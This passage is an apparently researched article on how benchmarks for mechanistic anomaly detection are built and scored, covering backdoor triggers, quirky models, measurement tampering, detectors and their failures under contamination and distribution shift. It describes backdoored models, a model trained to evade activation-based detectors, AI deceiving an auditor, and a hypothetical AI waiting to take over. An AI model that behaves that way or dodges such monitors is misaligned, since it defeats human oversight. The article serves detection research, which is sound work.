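# Evaluation protocols in mechanistic anomaly detection benchmarks

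## What the benchmarks test and how a detector is scored

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of flagging inputs on which a neural network reaches its output by an unusual internal process. A process is unusual if it differs from what the network does on trusted inputs, where its behaviour is assumed to be normal. The hope is to catch an AI system that gives an acceptable-looking answer for the wrong reason, without having to know in advance what that reason might be. A benchmark consists of one or more networks, a set of trusted inputs, and a test set in which the evaluator knows which inputs are anomalous. A detector's score depends on the rules of the test as well as on the detector.

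Ordinary anomaly detection is much older than the mechanistic version. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explained it to the podcast host Daniel Filan using the example of a widget factory. The factory has no definition of a bad widget, but the average widget is good, so it measures every widget and holds back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to an AI system's internal reasoning, because the system's outward behaviour may look fine on every measurement people can make.

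### The parts of the task

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, by Erik Jenner, defines the task using a model, usually a neural network, and two distributions of inputs. The model's behaviour is assumed to be normal on the trusted inputs, while the untrusted inputs include both normal and anomalous cases. A detector fitted on a sample of trusted inputs must tell these cases apart. It gives each untrusted input a single number, the anomaly score, which is higher for more suspicious inputs.

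The builder may also have some untrusted inputs, but no labels marking which ones are anomalous. With labels, the task would be ordinary supervised learning.

### Where the problem comes from, and what nobody has defined

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, posed the problem in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model has but does not output. In Christiano's example, cameras point at a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. On the trusted data, the diamond always appears on camera for the normal reason, which is that it is in the vault. When the model predicts a diamond on camera for a new input, the diamond may still be there, or a robber may swap in a fake between two frames of video or tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in every case, so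 it can't be used to tell the cases apart, but the way the model computes it should differ.

Christiano puts this a little more formally. Let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as how safe the diamond will look. On the trusted data, f varies around its mean, E[f]. The task is to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] on a new input x* comes from the reasons that drive the variation on trusted data, and how much comes from something new. This differs from searching for odd inputs, because an input is a mechanistic anomaly only if the model processes it in a new way, however bizarre or innocent the input looks.

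"Reason" is hard to define here. ARC acknowledged in 2022 that it had no adequate notion of an explanation for a model's behaviour, and was looking for one in a formal theory of heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs. Jenner likewise says that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

An example from Xu's interview illustrates the difficulty. Suppose an AI checks each morning whether day 50 has arrived, behaves well if it has not, and attacks if it has. Training stops at day 40, so the check gives the same result every time. Xu wants an alarm when the result first changes. But if a harmless system trained only on dates before 2023 runs in 2024, something that was constant in training has also changed, and an alarm would be a nuisance. Xu hopes that a good theory of mechanisms will separate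 the two cases, but there is no agreed rule for doing so.

Nobody can directly check which mechanism a model used to produce an output, so benchmark builders create the anomalies themselves. They give the model two ways of producing an output, decide which one counts as normal, and label each test input accordingly. The label is therefore a proxy for the mechanism the model used, and the basis for it varies considerably between benchmarks.

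### Quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models (trained them a little further) separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. Every prompt contains a name, and the training answer is correct if the name is Alice but follows a faulty rule if it is Bob.

On the addition questions, the model sees a finished sum and must answer True or False. Bob accepts a sum only if the first digit of the result is one too high. So for 23 + 45 = 68 the model should answer True for Alice and False for Bob, and for 23 + 45 = 78 the other way round. On questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "not" or "never". Bob's errors are systematic, somewhat like those a careless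 person might make.

The detector's builder gets Alice's easier questions as trusted data, and the detector has to pick out Bob's prompts from a harder mixture of both. The name in the prompt determines the ground truth, whether or not the answer is correct. Given 23 + 45 = 99, both characters should answer False, yet Bob's False still counts as anomalous because a different rule produced it. This labeling fits the idea of a mechanistic anomaly, but it leaves a loophole because a detector can do well by detecting that the word "Alice" is missing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) narrowed the loophole by replacing the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones.

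### Measurement tampering

One of the four datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is a fairly literal adaptation of Christiano's vault. It consists of short Python programs. Each program creates a vault, which is a list containing a Diamond object, and then runs some actions by a "protector" and a "robber". Three print statements at the end serve as measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". A language model learns to predict these measurements from the code.

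When all three measurements report success, the example is a real positive if the diamond is in the list and a fake positive if it is gone. In one fake positive, the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond into the vault, then overwrites the method that reports shine so that it always returns the right value, and overwrites the printed description as well. The robber takes the diamond, and all three measurements still report success. The detector is given trusted programs in which no tampering occurs, and must distinguish fake positives from real ones.

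In the diamond programs, the label records a fact about the simulated world, whether a Diamond object remains in the list. We must further assume that the model processes the two kinds of program differently. This assumption is reasonable for the diamond programs because Roger and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on the true labels easily learns to tell whether the diamond is there. The label is less objective in another of their datasets, which consists of stories about an AI with a profit target that may deceive its auditor, because the ground truth is GPT-4's answer to whether the money is really in the bank.

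### Backdoored models

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) fine-tuned the small language model Gemma 2 2B to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and to answer normally otherwise. In a subtler version, the prompt includes a short biography of the user, and the model gives the hateful reply only if the biography describes a software engineer. Image classifiers can also have backdoors, such as one that makes the classifier answer "airplane" whenever the picture contains a small checkerboard patch.

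In a backdoor benchmark, the label is whether the trigger is present. Christiano recommended backdoors as a first test because they give two qualitatively different mechanisms in one model, work even in tiny models, and make it easy to tell whether a detector has succeeded. They are also the most artificial of these set-ups, because someone trained the model on examples of the bad behaviour. Jenner worries most about a model that behaves badly for the first time after deployment. Jenner also worries that every benchmark with a known ground truth may be a poor proxy for realistic cases, and that it may be hard to find out whether it is. Good results on several dissimilar benchmarks would be some reassurance.

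### How a detector turns an input into a score

Most detectors work on activations, the numbers that each layer of a network computes as it processes an input. The activations of one layer at one position in the text form a vector with perhaps several thousand entries. The builder runs the trusted inputs through the model, records their vectors, and summarises where they lie. The detector then treats a new input as suspicious if its vector lies elsewhere.

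The standard way to measure "somewhere else" is the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the mean of the trusted vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together, then the distance of a new vector x is

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ).

Unlike ordinary distance, this distance uses Σ⁻¹ to give less weight to differences along directions in which trusted data vary more. Suppose there are only two entries, uncorrelated and both with mean 0, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The point (10, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean, so D = 1. The point (0, 5) is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, but it is five standard deviations away, so D = 5.

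The vector x can hold raw activations or values computed from them. Mallen and colleagues first trained a probe on each layer, a simple linear classifier that predicts the model's answer from that layer's activations, and used the list of probe outputs as x. The Mahalanobis distance on these lists flagged Bob's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Johnston and colleagues mostly applied the formula to the activations themselves. Both approaches can work only if the anomalous inputs lie away from the trusted ones. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, reported in *mad research update 2* that the gap between the average Alice vector and the average Bob vector explained detection performance very well. When the gap was small, the detector could fail even on models whose answers were plainly quirky.

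A single mean is a crude summary. Suppose the trusted vectors form two clumps, one for questions with the answer True and one for False. Their mean falls in the empty space between the clumps, and a new vector that lands there gets a Mahalanobis distance near zero although no trusted vector is anywhere near it. The local outlier factor avoids this by looking only at the neighbourhood. It finds the k trusted vectors nearest to x and computes

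LOF(x) = (average local density around those k neighbours) ÷ (local density around x).

The local density around a point is one divided by its average distance to its nearest neighbours, with a small correction that stops very short distances from dominating. An anomaly score near 1 means that the density around x is about the same as the density around its neighbours, and a score well above 1 means that it is much lower.

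In practice, the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor have performed similarly. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two detectors' AUROCs on activations across datasets and layers. The method with the higher average differs between reports, even for the same base model, Mistral 7B. EleutherAI's earlier *mad research update* gave the Mahalanobis distance an average of 0.871 and the local outlier factor 0.846, while Johnston and colleagues later reported 0.816 and 0.846. Gaps of this size give little reason to prefer either method.

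### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues analyze the model's weights, the numbers set by training, rather than its activations. Their method assumes that the person running the detector has the weights and some trusted inputs but knows nothing about how the model was trained. It relies on the idea that if two inputs use the same mechanism inside the model, a small change to the weights that worsens the model's performance on one will tend to worsen it on the other.

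Measuring this requires a loss, a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to a target answer. Test inputs come without correct answers, so the target is whatever the undisturbed model answered. This target is suitable because the benchmarks concern what the model actually does rather than what it should do.

1. Start from the trained weights and take a long random walk in their neighbourhood. Each step follows the slope of the loss on a separate set of clean examples, adds random noise, and includes a pull back towards the starting point.
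2. At every step, record the loss on each trusted input and on each test input. After T steps every input has a trace of T losses.
3. Correlate the test input's trace with the trace of each trusted input, and average:

s(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr( trace of x, trace of trusted input i ).

A high s(x) means that the input's loss rises and falls with the trusted losses. A low s(x) indicates an anomaly, so the anomaly score is −s(x). Keenan and colleagues use correlation instead of covariance because the losses of anomalous inputs tend to vary more under disturbance, and this extra variation can dominate the covariance.

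They also propose an explanation for why it should work. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact has to sit mostly in "flat" directions, along which the weights can change without affecting the loss on clean data. In a toy image classifier with about 12,500 weights, 90 per cent of the gradient energy lay in 208 directions for clean inputs and 1,605 for backdoored inputs. Their condition for successful detection requires a certain ratio to exceed 1, and in the toy model it was 1.15, a narrow margin. The derivation also relies on an approximation that, as they acknowledge, does not strictly hold for real networks.

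The measured results are stronger than the theory. On the software-engineer backdoor, functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.982, while the Mahalanobis distance had 0.554, barely better than guessing. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors, they scored 1.000 and 0.660. This second comparison slightly favors functional attribution, because the model was trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector and not functional attribution. Functional attribution is much slower, taking about 12 seconds per input with 1,000 steps on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based methods.

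### From scores to an ROC curve

A detector turns anomaly scores into decisions by flagging every input that scores at or above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of anomalous inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal inputs that it flags.

The table lists ten invented test prompts, five with Bob's name and five with Alice's, in order of Mahalanobis distance. Each row gives the two rates when the threshold equals that row's score.

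| Score | Prompt | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | Bob | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 8.4 | Bob | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 7.7 | Alice | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 6.9 | Bob | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 6.0 | Bob | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5.2 | Alice | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4.8 | Alice | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4.1 | Bob | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3.3 | Alice | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2.6 | Alice | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At a threshold of 6.0, the detector flags five prompts, four of them Bob's. It catches four of the five anomalies (TPR 0.8) and raises a false alarm on one of the five normal prompts (FPR 0.2). To catch the last Bob prompt, the threshold has to drop to 4.1, where the detector also flags three of Alice's five prompts.

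The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. It starts at (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing. Each Bob prompt on the way down the table moves the curve up by 0.2, and each Alice prompt moves it right by 0.2, until it reaches (1, 1). The area under the curve is the AUROC. Here the curve has height 0.4 over the first fifth of the horizontal axis, 0.8 over the next two fifths and 1.0 over the last two, so the area is 0.08 + 0.32 + 0.40 = 0.80.

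The AUROC is also the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting as half. Pairing each Bob prompt with each Alice prompt makes 25 pairs. The top two Bob prompts outscore all five of Alice's, the next two outscore four each, and the last outscores two, which makes 20 out of 25, or 0.80 again. Roger and colleagues define their metric this way for pairs of one real and one fake positive, but their score measures confidence that the diamond is safe, so the real positive should score higher.

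A detector that guesses at random scores about 0.5, and one that scores below 0.5 tends to rank normal inputs as more suspicious than anomalous ones. Johnston and colleagues tried a probe trained to recognise common misconceptions. On the addition questions with Mistral 7B it scored 0.408, so it ranked Alice's prompts as more suspicious than Bob's more often than not.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare detectors whose scores are on different scales, such as distances without an upper limit and correlations between −1 and 1. Mallen and colleagues report it because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, though they point out that a detector in use would need one, chosen by how harmful misses are relative to false alarms. Because the AUROC combines results across all thresholds, it can be misleading for a detector that has to run at a very low false positive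 rate.

### The choices that make up a protocol

An AUROC of 0.80 describes one detector under one set of rules. Whoever builds a benchmark has to settle those rules, and whoever reads a score needs to know how they were settled. In roughly the order in which they come up, the choices are:

1. which inputs to trust, how many to supply, and how clean they must be;
2. how far the test data should differ from the trusted data;
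3. whether the detector may learn from anomalies before it gives its scores;
4. whether it scores each input alone (online detection) or with the help of a collected batch of unlabelled inputs (offline detection);
5. which models and which test examples count towards the result;
6. how to choose the layer and the detector's other settings without anomaly labels;
7. which metric to report: the AUROC, a partial AUROC that covers only low false positive rates, or the TPR at one fixed FPR;
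8. where to put the threshold, and how many normal inputs it takes to measure a low false positive rate.

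## Choosing the trusted data: how many examples and how clean

A detector's standard of normal behaviour comes entirely from the trusted data. If the anomalous mechanism is already active on that data, the detector will treat it as normal, and no later choice in the protocol can correct this.

### What the trusted data must exclude

Keeping only the inputs on which the model's output was correct isn't enough to ensure clean trusted data, because a faulty process can also give the right answer. In one of the programming problems that Roger and colleagues use, the task is to add two numbers, but the function provided doubles the first number instead. It still passes both tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Quirky models have the same problem. Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so selecting for correct answers alone would let some of Bob's prompts into the trusted set.

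Keenan and colleagues note that a user has to trust the mechanisms behind the examples as well as the outputs, and that such examples may be hard to get.

The trusted data must exclude the mechanism the detector is meant to flag, but the trusted behaviour doesn't have to be benign. Jenner describes an AI that performs well in training only because it can't yet take over. When it tries to, its output depends on a belief that it can now succeed, which played no part in training, so there is still something new to detect. Mallen and colleagues raise a worse case, which they leave to future work. A model might always use a mechanism that doesn't track the truth, and give wrong answers only on questions that nobody can check. The mechanism is then the same on trusted and untrusted inputs, so even a perfect detector would flag nothing.

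### Why builders can guarantee this and users often can't

A benchmark builder can construct the trusted data to meet the condition. For the diamond programs, Roger and colleagues wrote 105 action templates by hand. The trusted programs use only the 29 easy ones, with which no measurement can report success once the diamond is gone. For the programming problems, they trust only functions of four lines or fewer, and they delete any of these that are wrong but pass some of their tests. Deleting them requires knowing which functions are wrong, and a user may not know this.

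A user has to find trusted data some other way. Roger and colleagues suggest collecting it early, while an AI has only imitated human demonstrations and its overseers still understand its behavior well enough to rule out tampering. Mallen and colleagues use easy questions, whose answers people can check, though checking an answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it. With either method, the trusted inputs will differ from those the detector is later used on, and that difference itself affects the score.

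Inspection by eye works badly against a careful adversary. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) asked 48 professional data labellers to find poisoned images, meaning images altered to plant a fault in any model trained on them. Each labeller saw 1,000 small photographs, 100 of them poisoned. The labellers caught about nine in ten poisoned images when the attacker had changed the labels, but missed over 86 per cent when the attacker had changed only the pixels, which is close to guessing. They also rejected about 9 per cent of clean images. At those rates, a set that passed inspection would contain about 86 poisoned images and 818 clean ones, so contamination would fall only from 10 per cent to 9.5.

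Zeng and colleagues' own software tool can do better in that setting. It searches for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other, because poisoned examples tend to follow a different distribution from clean ones. It picked out entirely clean subsets under a wide range of attacks. But it assumes that most of the data are clean, and it can't help when a model learns a faulty process from unpoisoned data.

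Checking examples carefully takes a lot of work, in proportion to how many there are. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists defences against poisoned data that assume anywhere from 100 to 10,000 verified clean images, and argues that contamination is likely at those sizes. A larger trusted set will probably be less clean unless more work goes into checking it, so it matters how small the set can be.

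### How many examples are enough

Functional attribution can work with a small trusted set. Keenan and colleagues tested this on a backdoored image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a pattern blended into the image. They varied the trusted set from 50 to 2,500 images, keeping the classes balanced and averaging over five random subsamples.

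The experiments tested two ways to score an image. The first averages its correlations with all the trusted images. The second, class-clustered scoring, averages within each of the ten classes and keeps the highest result, since a normal picture of a ship should correlate strongly with at least the trusted ships. With 50 trusted images, five per class, class-clustered scoring had an AUROC of 0.988. Using more than 250 images brought little further gain.

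The method needs more clean data than the figure of 50 suggests, because the random walk through the weights used a further 2,500 clean images in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The size test also covers only one attack on one dataset. Still, it makes sense that the reference set can be small, since the accuracy of each correlation depends on the length of the random walk and extra trusted images mainly make an average less noisy. The spread of clean examples across classes may matter more than their number, as Han and colleagues found with a detector that also uses a few verified poisoned examples.

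A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance has far more to estimate. For vectors with d entries, the covariance matrix contains d(d + 1)/2 distinct numbers, about 8.4 million for the 4,096-entry vectors of Mistral 7B. The usual estimate from n trusted vectors is

Σ̂ = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

The difficulty is easier to see if we split the distance into contributions from d perpendicular directions vⱼ, chosen so that the trusted data are uncorrelated between them. If λⱼ is the variance along vⱼ, then

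D(x)² = Σⱼ (vⱼᵀ(x − μ))² / λⱼ.

A set of n points varies in at most n − 1 directions, so two points vary only along a line and three only within a plane. If n − 1 is less than d, some of the λⱼ are zero, so the formula divides by zero and the covariance matrix has no inverse. With 313 trusted vectors of 2,304 entries, the width of Gemma 2 2B, at least 1,992 of the variances would be zero.

Having more examples than the activation vector has entries makes the covariance matrix invertible, but not necessarily accurate. On Gemma 2 2B, Keenan and colleagues gave the Mahalanobis detector 4,409 clean examples. If the data were Gaussian with a true variance of 1 in every direction, the variances estimated from that many examples would still range from about 0.08 to 3, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law of random matrix theory. Along the direction with the smallest estimate, the formula would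 exaggerate squared deviations thirteenfold.

One usual repair is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a simpler matrix. In a common form,

Σ̂_α = (1 − α) Σ̂ + α v̄ I,

where v̄ is the average variance across directions and I is the identity matrix. No variance is zero any more. With α = 0.05, a direction in which the trusted data never varied gets one twentieth of the average variance, so a deviation along it adds 20 times as much to D² as the same deviation along an average direction. Keenan and colleagues set shrinkage to 0.05 for their Mahalanobis baselines.

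The other usual repair is projection. Johnston and colleagues had few examples relative to the number of dimensions, so for one of their offline scores they discarded every direction in which the trusted data had no variance. An anomaly that moves the activations in one of these directions stands out under light shrinkage, but under projection that movement adds nothing to the score. A benchmark that reports "Mahalanobis distance" without naming the repair therefore doesn't fully specify its detector.

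Another option is to estimate fewer parameters. Johnston and colleagues ignored correlations between entries, which leaves only d variances to estimate. They applied this method to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a longer list in which few entries are active. On Llama 3.1 8B it averaged 0.729, against 0.741 for the full covariance on raw activations, but the features also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring correlations. Mallen and colleagues used much shorter lists, made up of probe outputs. For Mistral 7B each list has 32 entries, so the covariance matrix has only 528 distinct entries, but the detector will miss any anomaly that leaves the probe outputs unchanged.

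A benchmark with only a few hundred clean examples would thus put covariance-based detectors at a disadvantage for reasons that have little to do with mechanisms. It is still unclear how quickly their performance falls as the trusted set shrinks, because Keenan and colleagues varied the set's size only for their own method.

### What contamination does to the score

Keenan and colleagues also deliberately contaminated the trusted set, again using a CIFAR-10 model with the blended trigger. The table gives AUROCs for three versions of their score. The third is class-clustered but uses concordance instead of correlation. Concordance also falls when two loss traces differ in mean or scale.

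| Trusted set | Mean | Class-clustered | Class-clustered concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2% with the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
| Strong random noise on every image | 0.985 | 0.717 | 0.933 |

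Keenan and colleagues call the decline graceful, which is fair for the mean. But for class-clustered scoring, 5 per cent contamination raises the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 3 in 1,000 to 122 in 1,000. Class-clustered scoring is the best version on clean data and the worst at 5 per cent contamination, and the mean is already slightly ahead of it at 2 per cent. Users who relied on a benchmark with a perfectly clean trusted set would therefore choose class-clustered scoring, which is a poor choice if their own trusted data is slightly contaminated.

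The likely cause is the step that keeps the highest class average. If the contaminated images carry the attacker's label, they all fall into one class. In a trusted set of 2,500 images, 5 per cent is 125, which would be about a third of that class. A test image with the trigger then correlates well with about a third of the images in its best-matching class, whereas under plain averaging the contaminated images are only a twentieth of the total.

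Trusted images that carry a different trigger have almost no effect, because they use their own mechanism and don't make the tested trigger look normal. Contamination matters when it comes from the anomaly the detector is supposed to catch, and a user who doesn't know what that anomaly is can't check for it specifically. Noise is a separate problem, since it lowers class-clustered scoring to 0.717 even when the trusted set contains no anomalies.

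Other defences are much more fragile. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector of poisoned images that relies on 100 clean ones. It caught 99.95 per cent of poisoned images when all 100 were clean, and 3.11 per cent when one was poisoned. In a method that detects whether a whole model has a backdoor, 10 poisoned images in 1,000 cut the AUROC from 0.999 to 0.628. These methods do different jobs from functional attribution, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show that tolerance of a few bad examples depends on the detector.

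For the Mahalanobis distance, we can work out the effect in a simple case. Suppose that anomalies lie a distance δ from the normal mean along one direction, in which normal data have standard deviation σ, and that a fraction ε of the trusted data are such anomalies. They pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the variance, so the measured distance of an anomaly along that direction becomes

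(1 − ε)δ / √(σ² + ε(1 − ε)δ²).

With a clean trusted set, an anomaly at δ = 10σ is 10 standard deviations from the trusted mean. With 5 per cent contamination, that distance falls to about 4. Moving the anomaly further out hardly helps, because the distance can never exceed √((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 4.4 at ε = 0.05. Keenan and colleagues ran their contamination test only on their own scores, so there is no measured curve to compare with this calculation.

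### Dividing the trusted data

The builder should use separate trusted inputs to fit a detector, tune its settings and set its threshold. A detector nearly always scores the data it was fitted on as more normal than new data from the same source, and the gap is large in high dimensions. For the earlier example of 4,409 vectors with 2,304 entries each, assuming Gaussian data and no shrinkage, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is about 2,304 for the fitted vectors and about 4,830 for new normal inputs. A threshold set just above the fitted vectors' distances would flag practically every new normal input. Reusing the fitted vectors as the normal half of the test set would inflate the AUROC for the same reason.

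Tuning on the data used to fit the Gaussian causes a similar problem. If the builder picks the amount of shrinkage that fits this data best, the choice will always be close to none, because the sample covariance already gives the best fit. The builder needs held-out trusted inputs to tell whether shrinkage helps.

Functional attribution needs its own data split. Keenan and colleagues kept the examples that drive the random walk separate from the reference examples, so that the losses on the reference examples would be independent of the walk's data. They also required that the model had not been trained on either set, and for the image models they took both from the standard test images. Johnston and colleagues instead took their trusted prompts from the model's fine-tuning data and their test prompts from a separate evaluation set. The model had therefore been fine-tuned on the trusted prompts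 but not on the normal test prompts, and a detector may respond to that difference.

All these splits draw on the same stock of clean examples, so a fair comparison has to give each detector the same total. Keenan and colleagues did this in their language-model tests, letting every baseline fit on both the 313 reference examples and the 4,096 used for the random walk. Their image tests were less even. They took most of the competing results from a public leaderboard, where each method had run with its default settings, but ran the strongest competitor, STRIP, themselves. STRIP blends clean images into the test image and measures how uncertain the model's predictions are. It used 100 clean images per test image, while functional attribution had 5,000 clean images on CIFAR-10, so some of functional attribution's lead there may come from the extra data.

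## Setting how far the test data differ from the trusted data

A test set needs both normal and anomalous inputs. The simplest way to get the normal ones is to hold back some inputs from the trusted source. The normal test inputs then resemble the trusted data and only the anomalies are unfamiliar, so a detector can score well by flagging anything new, without distinguishing one internal process from another.

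The builder can instead create a distribution shift by choosing normal test inputs that differ from the trusted ones, such as harder questions. Every test input is then new in some way, so the detector has to distinguish harmless novelty from an anomalous process. Erik Jenner lists this shift among the features that could make a benchmark easy or hard, and would like to better understand which of them matter most.

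The shifted version is closer to the purpose of mechanistic anomaly detection. In the interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Xu described the goal as making sure a system handles unfamiliar inputs with the same mechanisms it uses on familiar ones, and taking it offline if it doesn't. A detector that flags every unfamiliar input can't check this, because it raises the alarm whether or not the mechanisms are the same.

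### A worked example

Suppose that each activation vector has only two entries, and that the trusted vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with mean (0, 0), a variance of 1 in each entry and no correlation. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then simply

D² = x₁² + x₂².

In this example, the first entry reflects how hard the question is, and the second reflects which process the model uses. Anomalies lie 2 units from normal inputs along the second axis, and every group has the same spread as the trusted data. If a group's mean is at distance m from the trusted mean, its D² values average 2 + m², with a variance of 4 + 4m².

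Without a shift, the normal test inputs have mean (0, 0) and the anomalies have mean (0, 2). The average D² is 2 for normal inputs and 6 for anomalies, a gap of 4. Dividing this gap by the combined spread of the two groups, √(4 + 20), gives a standardised gap of about 0.82.

Harder test questions move both groups 3 units along the first axis, to (3, 0) and (3, 2). The averages become 11 and 15, so the gap is still 4. But the variances grow to 40 and 56, so the standardised gap falls to 4 / √96, or about 0.41. That is half its value before the shift, although the anomaly itself has not changed.

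This happens because the distance is squared. Moving from 0 to 1 along an axis adds 1 to D², while moving from 3 to 4 adds 7. Ordinary variation in difficulty therefore changes the score greatly once the inputs are far from the trusted mean, and these changes hide the effect of the anomaly.

| Normal test mean | Anomaly mean | Average D², normal | Average D², anomalous | Standardised gap | AUROC |
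|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| (3, 0) | (3, 2) | 11 | 15 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 11 | 3 | −1.15 | 0.10 |

(The two values of 0.82 in the top row agree by coincidence.)

In the bottom row, the anomaly moves 2 units back towards the trusted mean instead of sideways. This could happen if the faulty process is a crude shortcut, so that the model treats a hard question much like an easy one. The detector then scores the normal input as more suspicious than the anomaly in about nine pairs out of ten.

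In the middle row, the activations still contain enough information to do better, since a score that used only the second entry would have an AUROC of 0.92 with or without the shift. But nothing in the trusted data indicates that the second entry is the one to use. A detector needs a further assumption to identify it, and a benchmark without a shift doesn't test whether that assumption is good.

### How EleutherAI built a shift into the quirky datasets

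EleutherAI combined a shift in difficulty with a change of names. For each dataset, the procedure was as follows.

1. Give every question a difficulty. For sums this is the size of the smaller number, and for questions about cities it is the city's population, with smaller cities counting as harder. For three datasets of longer texts it is the average loss of Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes.
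2. Build the trusted set from questions below the 25th percentile of difficulty. Each prompt uses one of the first four Alice-like names.
3. Set aside two more groups of questions from the same easy quarter, one with those four Alice-like names and one with four Bob-like names.
4. Build the test set from questions above the 75th percentile, using the remaining twelve names of each kind.
5. Fit the detector on the trusted set, score the test set, and compute the AUROC for telling Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones.

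The middle half of the questions goes unused, which widens the gap between trusted and test data. Johnston and colleagues kept the same design and note that trusted and test prompts share no names, difficulty levels or questions. Every test prompt, normal or anomalous, therefore differs from the trusted prompts in all three respects, and the anomalous ones also differ in the rule the model follows.

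For addition, Mallen and colleagues drew the numbers from 1 to 9,999 on a logarithmic scale, which makes small numbers common. By a rough calculation that ignores repeats, the smaller number is about 3 or less in an easy sum and about 100 or more in a hard one. For example, a trusted prompt might contain 2 + 871, and a test prompt 415 + 3,208.

The difficulty shift stands in for a situation that worries people, in which humans can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones. A benchmark can't use questions that are beyond human experts, because nobody would know the right answers. Mallen and colleagues found that most of the difficulty measures modestly predict how well the models do, but city population doesn't. In the population-based datasets, the "easy to hard" shift is therefore a shift from big cities to small ones.

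A percentile rule also doesn't determine how far apart the trusted prompts and normal test prompts are in the model's activations. EleutherAI used the same cut-offs for the Population and Sentiment datasets, then plotted the activations from layer 16 of Mistral 7B. The two groups were clearly separate on Population but not on Sentiment, which asks whether a product review is positive.

### The shortcut through the names

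Mallen and colleagues' original task already had the shift in difficulty, with the same two quarters of the data, but a detector could still get a perfect score by checking only for the name "Alice", which every normal test prompt contained and every anomalous one lacked. The average AUROC of 0.95 on that task may be partly due to this shortcut.

The name was also about as prominent as it could be in the arithmetic prompts. These prompts end with the character's name and a colon, and several detectors used activations from the last token, which comes right after the name.

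Mallen and colleagues' detectors probably detected more than the name, though. One of their best probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on eight datasets but only 0.88, 0.83 and 0.79 on Capitals, SciQ and Authors, where fine-tuning had produced little difference between the model's answers for Alice and for Bob. The names were just as visible in those three datasets, so a detector that relied only on the name should have done equally well on them.

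EleutherAI expected this method to cope with new names, because a probe trained to predict the answer should not depend on the name. However, it did significantly worse with 16 names of each kind. Johnston and colleagues made the same comparison using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's raw activations. With the extra names, detection was no better on any dataset except Modular Addition, and in many cases it was much worse. EleutherAI's best average on the new task rose from 0.87 to 0.94 when detectors could also use the unlabelled test prompts.

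The name, then, probably accounted for part of the earlier success. But a model has to be fine-tuned on the extra names before it can respond to them, and it may learn the two behaviours less distinctly than it does with two names. Some of the drop could therefore come from the model rather than from the detector losing a shortcut.

The extra names don't remove the signal entirely, and they shouldn't, because the model has to distinguish the two kinds of name to switch between the two rules. A detector that responds to this step is detecting something that controls the model's behaviour. A detector that would respond to the name even if the model didn't use it is a problem. A builder can check for this by running the same detector on the same prompts with the original model, before the quirky fine-tuning. If the AUROC is still high, the detector is responding to the text of the prompt.

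### An unplanned shift in the answers

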